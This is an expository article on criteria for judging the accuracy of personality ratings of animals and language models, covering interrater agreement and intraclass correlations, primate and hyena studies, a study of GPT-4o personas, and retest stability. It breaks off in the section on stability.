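# Accuracy Criteria for Personality Judgments of Animals and Language Models

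## What would make a personality rating of an animal or a language model accurate?

A personality judgment is accurate to the degree that it describes the individual being judged rather than the person making the judgment. Psychologists began studying the accuracy of personality judgments about people in the 1930s. Comparative psychologists, who study behavior across species, later studied it in judgments about animals, and the same issue now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots.

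A researcher who has watched a clan of spotted hyenas for years might rate one female 6 out of 7 on "assertive", and someone who has used a chatbot every day for a month might rate it 6 out of 7 on "agreeable". Either rating could be wrong. The hyena might give way at every carcass when the researcher is not there, and the chatbot might be curt with people who write to it less politely. But nobody can look up the true score. A physicist can check a suspect thermometer against a better one. Locurto (2007) points out in *Individual Differences and Animal Personality* that psychologists have no such benchmark for a trait, in humans or in animals.

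### Terms

The *subject* is the animal or language model whose personality is judged, and the *rater* is the person or model judging it. A *trait* is a lasting behavioral tendency that varies between individuals. Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, distinguishes two views of traits. On the summary view, "assertive" is shorthand for assertive acts that somebody has already observed, and it explains nothing. On the more widespread dispositional view, it refers to a latent tendency that appears in suitable situations, so a hyena can be assertive even while asleep. A summary can be wrong only about past behavior, but a claim about a disposition is also wrong if the subject later fails to act that way in situations that should bring out the trait.

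A *trait rating* is a score that a rater gives on a trait word or statement, based on an overall impression. *Behavior coding* means recording defined acts as they happen, by count, duration or latency (the time until the act begins). *Rating vs. Coding in Animal Personality Research* (2010), a brief report on ten small primates, makes the same distinction, with ratings usually based on the rater's experience with the animal and codings on what the animal is doing at that moment in a specific context. Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, coded curiosity in zoo apes by giving them oddly colored food. They timed how long each ape took to touch it compared with normal food and how long the ape explored it, and they counted the pieces it rejected. In a trait rating, a rater would instead give each ape a single score for "curious".

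Samuel Gosling, a psychologist whose reviews did much to organize research on animal personality, explained the choice between ratings and behavior codings to Scienceline with a thought experiment. You are leaving in a spaceship with two envelopes. One contains what your family and friends have said about your character, and the other contains a complete list of the behaviors somebody has observed in you. Which do you open to learn about yourself? Many researchers would like both, but studies that combine ratings with codings take a lot of time and money.

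Most of the trait words come from research on people. English has 17,953 of them by one count, and psychologists commonly group human traits into five broad dimensions, the *Big Five*: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Researchers start from ordinary language because people have long had to describe one another, and so have probably coined words for the differences that matter. Uher and Asendorpf object that this reasoning does not apply to animals. Humans have had little or no social life with orangutans, so there is no comparable reason to expect a systematic human vocabulary of orangutan traits. The same doubt applies to language models, which people have been describing for only a few years.

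*Reliability* is the extent to which a measure gives the same result with another rater or at another time. *Validity* is the extent to which it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. A person who rates every large dog as aggressive gives reliable ratings, but they may be wrong for most of those dogs.

### How a judgment can be wrong without a true score

*The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, favors critical realism, which means collecting all the information that bears on a judgment and deciding as well as possible, while accepting that the result will not be certain. For about thirty years, many psychologists avoided research on accuracy because they thought one person's judgment could be checked only against another's, with no way to decide between them. Funder connects this view with constructivism, the philosophy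 that there are only interpretations and no fact for them to match.

Psychologists can validate a personality judgment as they would a psychological test that has no benchmark. They look for *convergent validation*, in which different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. If a student, her friends and her parents all describe her as conscientious, and she then arrives on time for nearly every class over three semesters, the judgment is probably right. Funder's two main tests are whether judgments agree with one another and whether they predict behavior. The hyena rating fails if other experienced observers rank that female near the bottom of the clan, or if she gives way in most of the contests that someone else records.

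Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, which Uher and Asendorpf apply to animals, sets out four conditions for an accurate judgment. The subject must do something relevant to the trait, and the rater must be able to observe it, notice it, and draw the right inference from it. A judgment can fail at any of these points. For example, someone who uses a chatbot only to convert recipes gives it no occasion to be stubborn or yielding under pressure, so even a careful reading of those conversations will not show how it behaves under pressure.

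### Mischel's attack and the list of rival explanations

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that behavior varies too much from one situation to another for broad traits to describe people well. Hartshorne and May had found evidence of such variation in 1928, when they gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, steal and lie, apparently without risk of being caught. Krahe reports that the correlations between the different kinds of dishonesty ranged from about zero to .31. Mischel generalized the point, in a passage quoted in Funder's *Persons, behaviors and situations* (2009). He used the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers found whenever they compared a questionnaire score with a measure other than another questionnaire. Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to .40.

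Twenty years after Mischel's book, Douglas Kenrick and Funder reviewed the dispute in *Profiting from Controversy* (1988). They broke the case against traits into seven hypotheses, ordered from most to least damaging, and asked what evidence would count against each. Animal researchers later adopted the list, and it can also be applied to language models.

The most sweeping hypothesis is that traits exist only in the eye of the beholder. *Personality traits and the eye of the beholder*, which Kenrick had written with a colleague in 1980, describes how psychologists had read several lines of research as showing that everyday trait judgments are largely errors of the perceiver. If this were true, four people who separately rated the same hyenas would produce four unrelated rankings. *Consensus*, which is agreement between independent raters about the same subjects, would rule it out. But raters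 can agree for bad reasons, and most of the hypotheses on the list describe such reasons.

Word meaning alone can produce correlations between trait ratings. Anyone who knows English expects an "assertive" animal to be "bold" as well, and can fill in one score from the other without having seen the animal do anything bold. According to the systematic distortion hypothesis, correlations among remembered ratings follow word meaning more than behavior. However, two raters cannot work out which hyenas in a clan to call assertive from the word's meaning alone, so their agreement about particular hyenas is evidence that the ratings reflect more than word meaning. To check correlations between different traits, researchers also need to record whether the corresponding acts occur together.

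Two people can also agree about a dog because both know the base rates, meaning what dogs are generally like. If each of them gives every dog 6 for friendly, 5 for curious and 2 for aggressive, their scores for any one dog correlate perfectly across the three traits, even if neither has met the dog. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing scores across dogs, one trait at a time. Raters who give every dog a 6 for friendly then show no agreement about how dogs differ, because their scores don't vary.

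Raters who report differences may take them from a shared stereotype, such as that small dogs are nervous, big males are domineering, or a certain company's chatbots are preachy. In an experiment on people by Blackman and Funder, which the W. W. Norton chapter describes, judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation and then described one of the speakers. With longer viewing, agreement among the judges hardly changed, from a correlation of about .24 to .26, while their agreement with the speakers' self-descriptions rose from about .21 to .27. Funder thinks the judges began with common stereotypes and gradually replaced them with information about the person. The changes are small and self-descriptions are a fallible criterion, but the result shows that accuracy can improve with little change in consensus.

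To rule out stereotypes, a researcher can check whether raters agree about subjects that share the visible feature, such as dogs of one breed, and can compare the ratings with behavior recorded by someone else. The behavior check is not enough on its own, because if large dogs are calmer on average, a rater who knows only a dog's size will predict its behavior better than chance without knowing how that dog differs from others of its size.

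Raters may also agree because they have talked to each other. Zoo keepers discuss their animals, and one vivid story about an ape can determine its reputation for years. Researchers can rule this out if raters who have never discussed the animal agree, or if the ratings match records made by an observer who does not know the ratings. Uher and Asendorpf kept their raters and behavior observers unaware of each other's assessments for this reason. *Judge models* are language models that researchers use to rate the output of other models. Their developers may have trained them on much of the same text, which may partly explain their agreement.

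Raters who all know the subject from one kind of situation may also mistake the effect of the situation for a trait. An ape that keepers meet only at feeding time may strike all of them as excitable. Agreement between raters who know the subject from different settings would be evidence against this error, as would a difference between the subject and others in the same setting. If many people rate a chatbot as patient but all of them know it from conversations about homework, their agreement alone does not rule out the error.

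According to the mildest hypothesis, traits are real and raters detect them, but traits are too weakly linked to behavior to matter. Kenrick and Funder's side had three replies.

Trait psychologists claim that people show *relative consistency*, meaning that the order among individuals stays stable across situations. They had never claimed that people act the same everywhere, an idea that Kenrick and Funder called a straw man, as Krahe notes. *The Person-Situation Debate*, another chapter of Funder's W. W. Norton textbook, gives the example that nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party is probably also the most talkative in the queue.

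A trait is also a claim about behavior in general, which makes a single act a poor criterion. If any one act correlates only .20 with any other, the average of twenty acts will correlate about .83 with the average of twenty more, because chance variation cancels out. (The formula is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between single acts and *k* is the number of acts in each average.)

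The last reply concerns how large a correlation of .40 is in practice. When predicting which of two equally common outcomes will occur, the share of correct predictions is 0.5 + *r*/2. That gives 65 percent for a correlation of .30 and 70 percent for .40, against 50 percent for guessing. Funder and Daniel Ozer also converted the effects from famous experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, to correlations and got values between .36 and .42. Dismissing traits as unimportant because of correlations this size would therefore mean dismissing situations too.

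Funder, who took part in the debate, wrote in 2009 that it had ended as a serious scientific conversation decades before. But Krahe raises a difficulty that the replies do not resolve. If two of four people change a great deal between situations and the other two do not change at all, the order among the four may shift and the correlation will be low, even though two of them were perfectly consistent. A correlation across a group, whether low or high, therefore does not show whether each member has the trait.

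### The list comes to animals

In *From mice to men*, Gosling (2001) reviewed the scattered literature on animal personality. Most studies examined differences within a species, using either behavior codings or trait ratings. He concluded that ratings were generally reliable and showed some validity. He also discussed seven factors that could affect reliability and four obstacles to validation. Comparing species was harder because researchers had no standard set of trait words.

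In *Are we barking up the right tree?*, Gosling and Vazire (2002) applied criteria from the person–situation debate to animals, citing Kenrick and Funder. They concluded that observers of animals agree strongly with one another, that their ratings predict behavior and real-world outcomes, and that the ratings are not merely projections of the observers' *implicit personality theories*, their prior beliefs about which traits go together. Projection is a greater concern here than in research on people, because every rater is human and brings human categories to the animal. Researchers have also looked for projection directly in dogs and their owners.

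Six years later, however, Uher and Asendorpf wrote that animal researchers had addressed the standard criteria less systematically than researchers on humans had, and with far less data. Only a few primate studies had established that ratings were stable when raters repeated them. Uher and Asendorpf knew of no primate study that had validated its traits by measuring several traits with several methods at once.

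### Asking informants and asking the subject

Animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so researchers use *informant ratings*, which are trait ratings by people who have observed the subject. In a typical study, *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)* (Gosling, 1998), four observers who knew the animals well rated 34 hyenas. With the resulting grid of subjects by raters, a researcher can work out how much of the variation in scores comes from differences among the hyenas and how much from differences among the observers. Gosling could also test whether dominance status, sex, age or appearance accounted for the dimensions he found, which helps address the concern that observers' ratings reflect stereotypes.

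Most studies of personality in language models use *self-report*, in which the subject answers a questionnaire about itself. The researcher presents a statement such as "I get upset easily", asks for a number from 1 to 5, and adds up the answers using the scoring key for humans. This is quick and cheap, and is also the most common method with people. It is justified for people because, although outsiders judge visible traits such as talkativeness fairly well, people's own reports are more informative about worries and beliefs, which are hard to observe.

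Whether a language model has any comparable access to its own tendencies is an empirical question that a questionnaire alone cannot answer. A model has learned from human text which answers go together and which sound good, so it could produce a coherent profile even if that profile did not match its behavior. Self-report also provides only one rater per subject. Giving a model the same questionnaire repeatedly shows how consistent its answers are, but not whether an independent rater would agree with them.

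Researchers can also use the informant design with language models. People or judge models can read a model's conversations and rate it as keepers rate apes, while someone else counts how often it did certain things in those conversations, such as apologize or abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Researchers can then apply the same tests to this study as to a study of hyenas.

### What counts as one subject

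A researcher studying 34 hyenas has 34 subjects, because each hyena has one body and one life. With a language model, the researcher has to decide what counts as one subject, and there are at least four candidates.

The subject may be a set of *weights*, the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds to any input. It may be a *release*, the product a company offers under a name. The company can change the weights, hidden instructions or settings without changing the name, so one release need not correspond to one set of weights. The subject may also be a *prompted persona*, a model instructed to act as a certain character, such as a shy librarian. Or it may be a single *conversation*, in which everything written so far affects what the model writes next.

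The meaning of a result depends on whether the subjects are sets of weights, personas or conversations. A researcher who studies weights will have few subjects, and some will be closely related, because developers often build one model from another. Personas are easy to produce by the thousand, but the researcher creates the differences between them. A rater who recovers those differences has shown that the model follows instructions and that the rater can recognize the results. This is useful to know, but it doesn't reveal a trait that the model already had. Much of the difference between conversations may come from the human partner. The levels are also nested, so variation between a model's conversations is noise to average away when the subject is the set of weights, but is what the researcher hopes to measure when the subject is the conversation.

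Whatever the choice, the study needs several subjects that differ. Consensus is usually measured by an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in ratings due to differences between subjects, which is zero if the subjects do not differ. Stability, the separation of traits and the match with behavior all rest on correlations across subjects. Computing a correlation means dividing by the spread of scores on each measure, so it is undefined when every subject has the same score. Suppose fifty people give one chatbot 6 out of 7 for agreeableness. They might have given any chatbot a 6, so their agreement is weak evidence that they noticed something about this one. The evidence is better if one rater gives three chatbots 6, 4 and 2 and another gives them 7, 5 and 3, because the raters rank the chatbots in the same order even though they disagree about every score.

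The claim that language models in general are agreeable compares them with another population, presumably people, much as one might compare hyenas with dogs. Evidence that raters can tell one model from another does not establish this claim, because the same word on the same scale may measure different things in the two populations.

The criteria correspond to the rival explanations as follows. Some of these explanations, such as a passing state or a general good impression, are additions to Kenrick and Funder's seven.

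| Criterion | Rival explanation it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Independent raters agree about which subjects are higher on a trait | The trait exists only in the rater's eye; raters share only word meanings or base rates |
| Raters agree without having talked, and from different settings | Raters repeat each other; raters mistake a shared situation for a trait |
| Ratings hold over time | Raters caught a passing state |
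| Little of the rating depends on who the rater is | Raters project themselves or their expectations |
| Rated traits go together as recorded acts do | Correlations between traits come from word meaning |
| Ratings of different traits come apart | Raters give one general good or bad impression |
| Ratings match behavior that someone else recorded | Raters share a false stereotype; links to behavior are too weak to matter |
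| Ratings predict later outcomes | Links to behavior are too weak to matter |
| Ratings correspond to something measurable in the brain, the body or the model's internals | The trait word labels an impression and nothing in the subject |

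## Do independent raters agree about the same subject?

People who rate the same animals usually agree moderately. In studies of hyenas, monkeys and apes, one person's rating of an animal on one trait typically has a reliability of about .34 to .45, and the average of several people's ratings has a reliability of about .55 to .77. Agreement on individual traits varies far more, from almost none about which hyenas are curious to strong agreement about which bonobos are dominant. There is less evidence on language models, and much of it comes from raters that are also language models.

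### The intraclass correlation

Suppose three keepers each rate the same chimpanzees for boldness. Each score is the sum of the overall average, the chimpanzee's departure from that average, the keeper's general leniency or severity, and a residual. The residual includes both chance error and anything specific to that keeper's view of that chimpanzee. As Shrout and Fleiss (1979) explain in *Intraclass Correlations*, a researcher cannot separate the two with only one rating from each keeper for each animal.

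Let *S* be the variance between subjects and *E* the residual variance. Leaving leniency aside, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater is *S* / (*S* + *E*). To estimate *S*, the researcher averages the *k* scores that each chimpanzee received. These averages differ partly because the chimpanzees differ and partly because the residuals have not fully canceled out, so their variance is *S* + *E*/*k*. Multiplying by *k* gives the between-subject mean square, *B*, which is a standard output of an analysis of variance. Since *B* = *kS* + *E*, it follows that *S* = (*B* − *E*) / *k*, and substituting this into the ratio gives

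ICC(3,1) = (*B* − *E*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1)*E*).

Averaging over *k* raters shrinks the residual variance to *E*/*k*. The share that comes from subjects is then *S* / (*S* + *E*/*k*), which simplifies to

ICC(3,*k*) = (*B* − *E*) / *B*.

In ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*), the 3 stands for the third rating design in Shrout and Fleiss's paper, in which the same raters score every subject and the researcher does not generalize to other raters. The 1 or *k* shows whether the figure applies to one rater's scores or to the average of *k* raters' scores.

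If the between-subject mean square is 6, the residual mean square is 2 and there are three raters, the single-rater ICC is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 × 2), or .40. For the average of the three raters, it is (6 − 2) / 6, or .67. The Spearman-Brown formula, which calculates the reliability of an average from the reliability of one of its parts, gives the same result: 3 × .40 / (1 + 2 × .40) = .67. Raters here take the place of acts in the earlier example, where the same formula raised a correlation of .20 between single acts to .83 between averages of twenty acts.

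A low ICC can come from poor raters or from similar subjects. Suppose the same keepers, working just as carefully, rate a second group of chimpanzees that are more alike. The residual mean square is still 2, but the between-subject mean square is only 3. The ICC falls to 1/7, or .14, for one rater and to .33 for the average of three. The keepers' errors are no larger, but the variance between subjects is a quarter of its earlier value. Raising the ICC of the average to .80 would take six such raters for the first group and 24 for the second.

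The ICC is negative when *B* is smaller than *E*, meaning that the subjects' averages differ by less than expected from the residual variance alone. Two keepers who rank the animals in opposite orders would produce a negative ICC. An ICC from a small sample is imprecise. For three raters and an estimate of .40, Shrout and Fleiss's method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about .01 to .77 with ten subjects and roughly .2 to .6 with 34.

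### Consistency and absolute agreement

ICC(3,1) measures *consistency*, which is whether raters place subjects in the same order with similar gaps between them. A keeper who scores every chimpanzee two points higher than the other keepers will not lower it. ICC(2,1) measures *absolute agreement* and counts differences like this as error. Its denominator has the extra term *k*(*J* − *E*) / *n*, where *J* is the between-rater mean square and *n* the number of subjects. For the two raters who gave three chatbots 6, 4 and 2 and 7, 5 and 3, consistency is 1.00 and absolute agreement is .89. The difference is much larger in Shrout and Fleiss's example, where four judges rate six subjects with a consistency of .71 and an absolute agreement of .29, because the judges use very different parts of the scale.

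Which measure of agreement matters depends on how the scores will be used. If the same raters score every animal and the ratings will be correlated with something else, a severe rater lowers all the scores equally, which doesn't change the correlation. If different raters score different animals, differences in severity can look like differences between the animals. In *Personality, Stereotypy, and Responses to Crate Entry in Captive Giant Pandas*, each area of the breeding center had its own team of keepers and managers, and four raters per area scored only that area's pandas on 19 adjectives. The researchers calculated consistency within each area. This is a fair test of whether teammates agree, but even a high value would not show that a 5 from one team means the same as a 5 from another.

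Shrout and Fleiss report that the statistician John Bartko thought consistency was never an appropriate measure of rater reliability. They disagreed, and animal researchers have mostly sided with them. The psychologist Alexander Weiss, who has led much of the questionnaire research on primates, gives the reason in *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire* (2017). The people who know a zoo's animals best are not a random sample of all possible raters, so he treats them as the only raters of interest. This is reasonable for comparing one chimpanzee with another. It is less reasonable for judging whether a single chatbot is agreeable, because raters who differ by three points on every chatbot do not agree about how agreeable any one of them is.

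### Agreement in hyenas and primates

The four observers in Gosling's hyena study had known the 34 animals, a captive colony in Berkeley, for an average of 6.3 years. Hyena experts and three of the observers first agreed on definitions of 44 traits in terms of hyena behavior, and the observers practiced using the scale on two dogs they knew. Over 26 weeks, each observer then rated every hyena from 1 to 5, in a different random order from the other observers. Gosling reported agreement as coefficient alpha, which in this design equals ICC(3,*k*). The median alpha across traits was .71 for the four observers' average rating, which converts to about .38 for a single observer under the Spearman-Brown formula. Agreement was highest for "aggressive" (.90) and "greedy" (.85), and lowest for "careful" (.25), "exploratory" (.19) and "curious" (.05).

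Gosling noticed that scores on the few traits with low agreement also varied little between hyenas, and he attributed the low agreement to this. Within each sex, scores for "careful" had a standard deviation of less than 0.4 points, compared with 0.87 to 1.01 for "aggressive". The hyenas may have been equally careful, as in the example of the similar chimpanzees. But their average scores would also be close together if they differed in carefulness and the observers failed to notice, and we cannot tell which happened from the ratings alone.

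King and Figueredo's *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (1997) set the pattern for later work on apes. Keepers, volunteers and researchers rated 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives, nearly all from a list of human Big Five terms. Each adjective came with one to three sentences tying it to chimpanzee behavior, such as screaming, grimacing and running away for "fearful". Weiss thinks these sentences are important because they leave raters less room to decide what a word means. Overall reliability was .75, and single adjectives ranged from .55 to .81. King and Figueredo reported these figures as η, a different statistic from the ICC, so they are not evidence that raters agreed more about chimpanzees than about hyenas.

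Their list grew into the 54-item Hominoid Personality Questionnaire. In *Personality in Bonobos*, Weiss, Staes and colleagues (2015) used it to collect ratings of 154 bonobos, about 80 percent of the captive population in Europe and the United States, and had 42 of them rated again more than five years later. Pritchard, Bliss-Moreau and colleagues (2024) studied rhesus, long-tailed and bonnet macaques in *Personality trait structures across three species of Macaca*. *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* has the smallest sample in the table below, 14 chimpanzees, and used a 12-item questionnaire.

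| Study | Subjects | One rater | Average of raters | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gosling | Hyenas | .38 (median, converted) | .71 (median) | Aggressive | Curious |
| Weiss and colleagues, first round | Bonobos | .34 | .55 | Submissive | Sensitive |
| Weiss and colleagues, second round | Bonobos | .45 | .69 | Dominant | Erratic |
| Pritchard and colleagues | Three macaque species | .34 (retained items) | .68 (retained items) | | Sensitive (dropped in all three species) |
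| *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* | Chimpanzees | .38 | .77 | Aggressive | Creative |

The single-rater values are the ones to compare, since the averages depend on how many raters each study had. They are surprisingly close for such different animals and questionnaires. Hani Freeman and Gosling reviewed primate research in 2010 and found agreement comparable to that for established human questionnaires. In the bonobo study, however, agreement varied widely by trait. The single-rater ICC was .70 for "submissive" and .04 for "sensitive" in the first round, and .82 for "dominant" and .09 for "erratic" in the second.

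Raters tend to agree most about traits that involve threats, attacks and giving way. One likely reason is that these traits are easier to see. A keeper can see one bonobo take food from another, but has to infer that a bonobo is sensitive to the others' feelings. Predictability is also hard to judge, because a rater has to compare many occasions. When 21 people rated 143 chimpanzees for *Scale development and construct validation of a chimpanzee rating scale*, "predictable" was the only one of 41 items that proved unreliable.

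Weiss tested whether raters agree more on concrete items, as they should if vague wording is the main cause of disagreement, and found no statistically significant difference. The data came from a study of crab-eating macaques and brown capuchin monkeys by Jana Uher, a critic of trait ratings, and her colleagues. Raters had scored each animal on adjectives, such as impulsive, and on descriptions of acts, such as shaking trees or slapping others when it disliked something. In the capuchins, the mean single-rater ICC was .43 for adjectives and .39 for acts. In the macaques, it was .39 for adjectives and .43 for acts on one occasion, and .43 for adjectives and .40 for acts on another. However, the raters scored the acts from memory rather than recording them as they happened.

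### Dropping traits on which raters disagree

Before looking for broad dimensions, researchers usually discard the items on which raters did not agree. Weiss drops an item only if its ICC is zero or negative. Reviewers have objected that this standard is far too lenient. He replies that a low ICC may mean that a trait is rare in the sample, not that it is unimportant. He compares it to the heritability of stomach cancer, which is only about 1 percent but was still statistically significant in a study of some 9.6 million people. No study of apes could detect an effect that small, so he prefers to keep a doubtful item until there is better evidence against it. He also argues that analyses of dimensions are more stable with more items, and that an item consisting of random error is unlikely to be meaningfully related to any dimension.

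Gosling's hyena study gives some reason to doubt the last argument. He kept all 44 traits, and the three most strongly tied to the dimension he named Curiosity were "exploratory", "impulsive" and "curious", although the reliabilities of the observers' average ratings on them were only .19, .37 and .05. An observer who wrongly thought a hyena exploratory may also have rated it high on impulsive and curious. Such correlated errors can help form a dimension even when the other observers do not share them.

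A cut-off at zero also lets through nearly half of the items on which the animals do not differ at all, because chance alone can produce a positive ICC. Weiss, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, required a positive ICC in each of two chimpanzee communities, which would admit only about a quarter of such items. They dropped 5 of 24 items: "thoughtless", "unemotional", "vulnerable", "conventional" and "cool". Of the four items they had chosen to measure neuroticism, only "stable" and "excitable" remained.

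Stricter cut-offs have the opposite drawback. *Personality matters*, a study of captive African lions with five raters, required an ICC of at least .75 for the raters' average and dropped any trait that failed at either of two sites. This left 18 of 52 traits. The reported range of .76 to .99 covers only those 18, so its lower end could not have been below .75. Any average taken over retained traits overstates how well people agree about all the traits the researchers set out to measure.

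In simulations for *The State and Expectations of Interrater Reliability in Nonhuman Personality Research* (2026), Pritchard varied the reliability cut-off for keeping a trait. Raising it admitted fewer traits on which the simulated subjects did not differ, but often rejected more on which they did. Chance has more influence when there are few raters, and in about two thirds of the primate samples Pritchard lists, each animal had fewer than four raters on average. But when Pritchard and colleagues repeated their macaque analyses with several cut-offs, the choice had little influence on the personality dimensions they found.

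### How well raters know the subject and each other

Most researchers choose raters who have known the animals for years. Gosling cites Martau, Caine and Candland's 1985 study of four primate species as evidence that observers who know the animals can agree well. But the Gombe study shows that agreement does not simply rise with length of acquaintance.

The 18 raters at Gombe were Tanzanian field assistants who had watched chimpanzees for up to 35 years. They followed one animal from dawn to dusk each day and recorded its feeding, fighting, mating, grooming and hunting. Between two and nine of them rated each of the 128 chimpanzees, and they had known the animals they rated for about 11 years on average. Despite this experience, their agreement was at the low end of the range found in earlier chimpanzee studies.

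Several things may have lowered agreement between the raters. Some assistants had retired or moved to the other community, so two raters might remember the same chimpanzee at different stages of its life. The researchers had also translated the questionnaire into Swahili and shortened it. And a rater who has seen an animal in many situations has more evidence to weigh, and may weigh it differently from a colleague. Keepers who know an ape only from feeding time may agree more but judge it less accurately. In research on people, where accuracy is easier to check, a 2010 meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones found that family and friends gave more accurate ratings than coworkers, who may see someone every day but mostly in one setting.

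The ICC cannot show whether agreement comes from conversation. When keepers base their scores on the same story about an ape, their agreement counts as variance between subjects, just as it would if each keeper had seen the behavior.

Researchers try to keep raters from influencing each other, but their precautions mostly cover the period of the study. Gosling told his observers not to discuss the hyenas' personalities until they had finished. The assistants at Gombe received a similar instruction, and when two of them filled in questionnaires at the same time, they sat at desks on opposite sides of the room. In the bonobo study, three people at one zoo produced some of their ratings together, and Weiss and colleagues counted each joint rating as one rater's. These steps can't undo what colleagues told each other over the previous six or ten years. Pairing a dog's owner with a friend who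 knows the dog has the same weakness, because owners talk to their friends about their dogs.

Raters may also agree because they all know the same fact, such as an animal's rank. In the hyenas, scores on Assertiveness, the dimension that includes "aggressive" and "bold", correlated .84 with an index of dominance, so four people who knew only the hyenas' ranks could have agreed quite well about these traits. Rank can't explain the agreement about "high strung" (.84) or "active" (.83), because those traits belong to Excitability, which was almost unrelated to dominance (a correlation of .02). This makes the agreement about excitability more impressive than the slightly higher agreement about aggressiveness.

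### Pooling observers of language models

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) applied the informant design to language models. Their subjects were 100 personas that GPT-4o was prompted to play. Each persona had a name, an age, a gender and a strength from 1 to 6 on each Big Five trait, which the prompt expressed in adjectives such as "timid" and "silent". GPT-4o also played 15 observers for each subject: five relatives, five friends and five people who knew the subject from work. Each observer talked with the subject in five everyday scenarios, such as a mentor asking for advice about a project, and then rated it on 50 statements. A subject's average rating therefore drew on 75 conversations.

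Huang and Hadfi compared the averages with the strengths written into the prompts. The rank correlations were between .84 and .86 for four of the five traits and .55 for openness, which they consider harder to see in behavior. Adding observers made little difference for openness. For the other traits, it helped up to about five to seven observers and made little difference after that. The researchers liken this range to the innermost circle of human social networks, which contains about five people. However, averaging alone would produce a similar curve, whoever the observers were. If one observer had a reliability of .40, the Spearman-Brown formula would give .77 for five observers, .82 for seven and .91 for fifteen.

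The correlations measure how closely the observers' ratings matched the instructions, not how well the observers agreed with one another. The researchers had also made the subjects very different from each other. Commercial chatbots may differ much less in agreeableness than personas with strengths from 1 to 6. If so, equally good raters would agree less about them, as with the similar chimpanzees.

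A more serious problem is that all fifteen observers were the same model. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors, which cancel out in the average. If GPT-4o tends to mistake politeness for warmth, all fifteen copies will overrate the warmth of the same polite personas, and adding more copies will not correct the error. Their agreement would look like evidence about the subjects, as it does when keepers agree about an ape because they repeat the same story.

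This makes one of the study's main findings hard to interpret. The observers rated the personas 0.91 points higher on agreeableness, on a five-point scale, than the personas rated themselves. Huang and Hadfi attribute the gap to bias in the self-reports. They suspect that the self-reports simply repeat the prompt, while training to please users makes the model behave more agreeably than the prompt asks. A persona called Ethan, set to the lowest level of agreeableness, rated himself 1.7, but he was hesitant and apologetic in a conversation with his mentor, and the observers' average was 3.0. But lenient observers would produce a gap in the same direction. The observers' ratings also varied with their roles. Observers who were colleagues rated the personas slightly higher on conscientiousness than friends or relatives did. The personas may have behaved more conscientiously at work, or GPT-4o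 may rate colleagues higher regardless of how they behave. Showing the same conversation to observers with different roles would separate these explanations.

As a partial check, Huang and Hadfi recruited 16 native English speakers, who each read five conversations between a subject and an observer and then responded to the same 50 statements, in about 15 minutes. The human ratings of agreeableness differed by an average of 0.47 points from the model observers' ratings and 1.19 points from the self-reports, which supports the researchers' view that the self-reports were too low. The rank correlation between human and model observers was .85 for agreeableness and .76 for extraversion, but only .48 for openness, .43 for conscientiousness and .42 for neuroticism. With 16 ratings, a correlation of .43 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −.1 to .8, so the sample is too small to show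 much about agreement on those last three traits.

It also compares people with models, not people with each other. To measure human consensus, several people would have to rate the same set of models independently. The researcher would then have to decide what each person sees. Raters who all read the same transcripts may agree because of one striking exchange. If raters hold their own conversations instead, each rater's style of talking affects how the model replies. A third option, which isn't possible with hyenas, is to ask each model the same questions many times and give every rater a different set of the answers. The raters would then have no single incident in common, so agreement about which models are more agreeable would be better evidence that the models differ.

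## Do ratings hold over years, sessions and model versions?

When researchers rate or test animals twice, the animals mostly keep similar rankings, with average retest correlations of roughly .4 to .8. The correlation depends on the trait, the interval and whether the same people rate the animals both times. Language models can give nearly identical questionnaire answers when a researcher repeats the same prompt, but their scores may shift when the wording changes or a conversation goes on. Agreement between raters cannot show that a trait lasts, because all of a chimpanzee's keepers may have rated it during a month when it was behaving worse than usual.

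### Rank order, average level and profile

Suppose keepers rate four chimpanzees for boldness on a scale from 1 to 7, and rate them again ten years later.

| Chimpanzee | First rating | Second rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 7 |

Every score has risen by two points, but the order is the same. *Rank-order stability*, usually measured as the correlation between the two sets of scores, is 1.00, while the *average level* has risen from 3.5 to 5.5. The order can also change while the average stays the same. If the second ratings had been 5, 4, 3 and 2, the average would still be 3.5, but the correlation would be −1.00.

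*Profile stability* is the degree to which one subject's pattern of scores across many traits stays the same over time. A chimpanzee that scores 6 for bold, 4 for sociable and 2 for anxious, and later scores 5, 3 and 1, has kept its profile. A researcher measures this by correlating the animal's trait scores at the two times. But as with the base rates for dogs, a rater who describes a typical chimpanzee twice will also produce a high correlation. The researcher can remove this effect by subtracting the group's average on each trait before calculating the correlation.

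None of these measures can distinguish a poor rating from a real change in personality. An adolescent chimpanzee may become bolder as it grows up, and accurate ratings should then change too.

### Why new raters make a stronger test

A keeper who rates a chimpanzee twice may remember the first answers, or may have formed an opinion years ago and stopped revising it. The residual variance in the previous section's formulas can be split into two parts to show how much this matters. Let *S* be the variance from lasting differences between the chimpanzees, *O* the variance from one keeper's lasting private opinions of them, and *N* the variance from passing noise. If the chimpanzees do not change, the expected retest correlation is

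same keeper: (*S* + *O*) / (*S* + *O* + *N*)

new keeper: *S* / (*S* + *O* + *N*).

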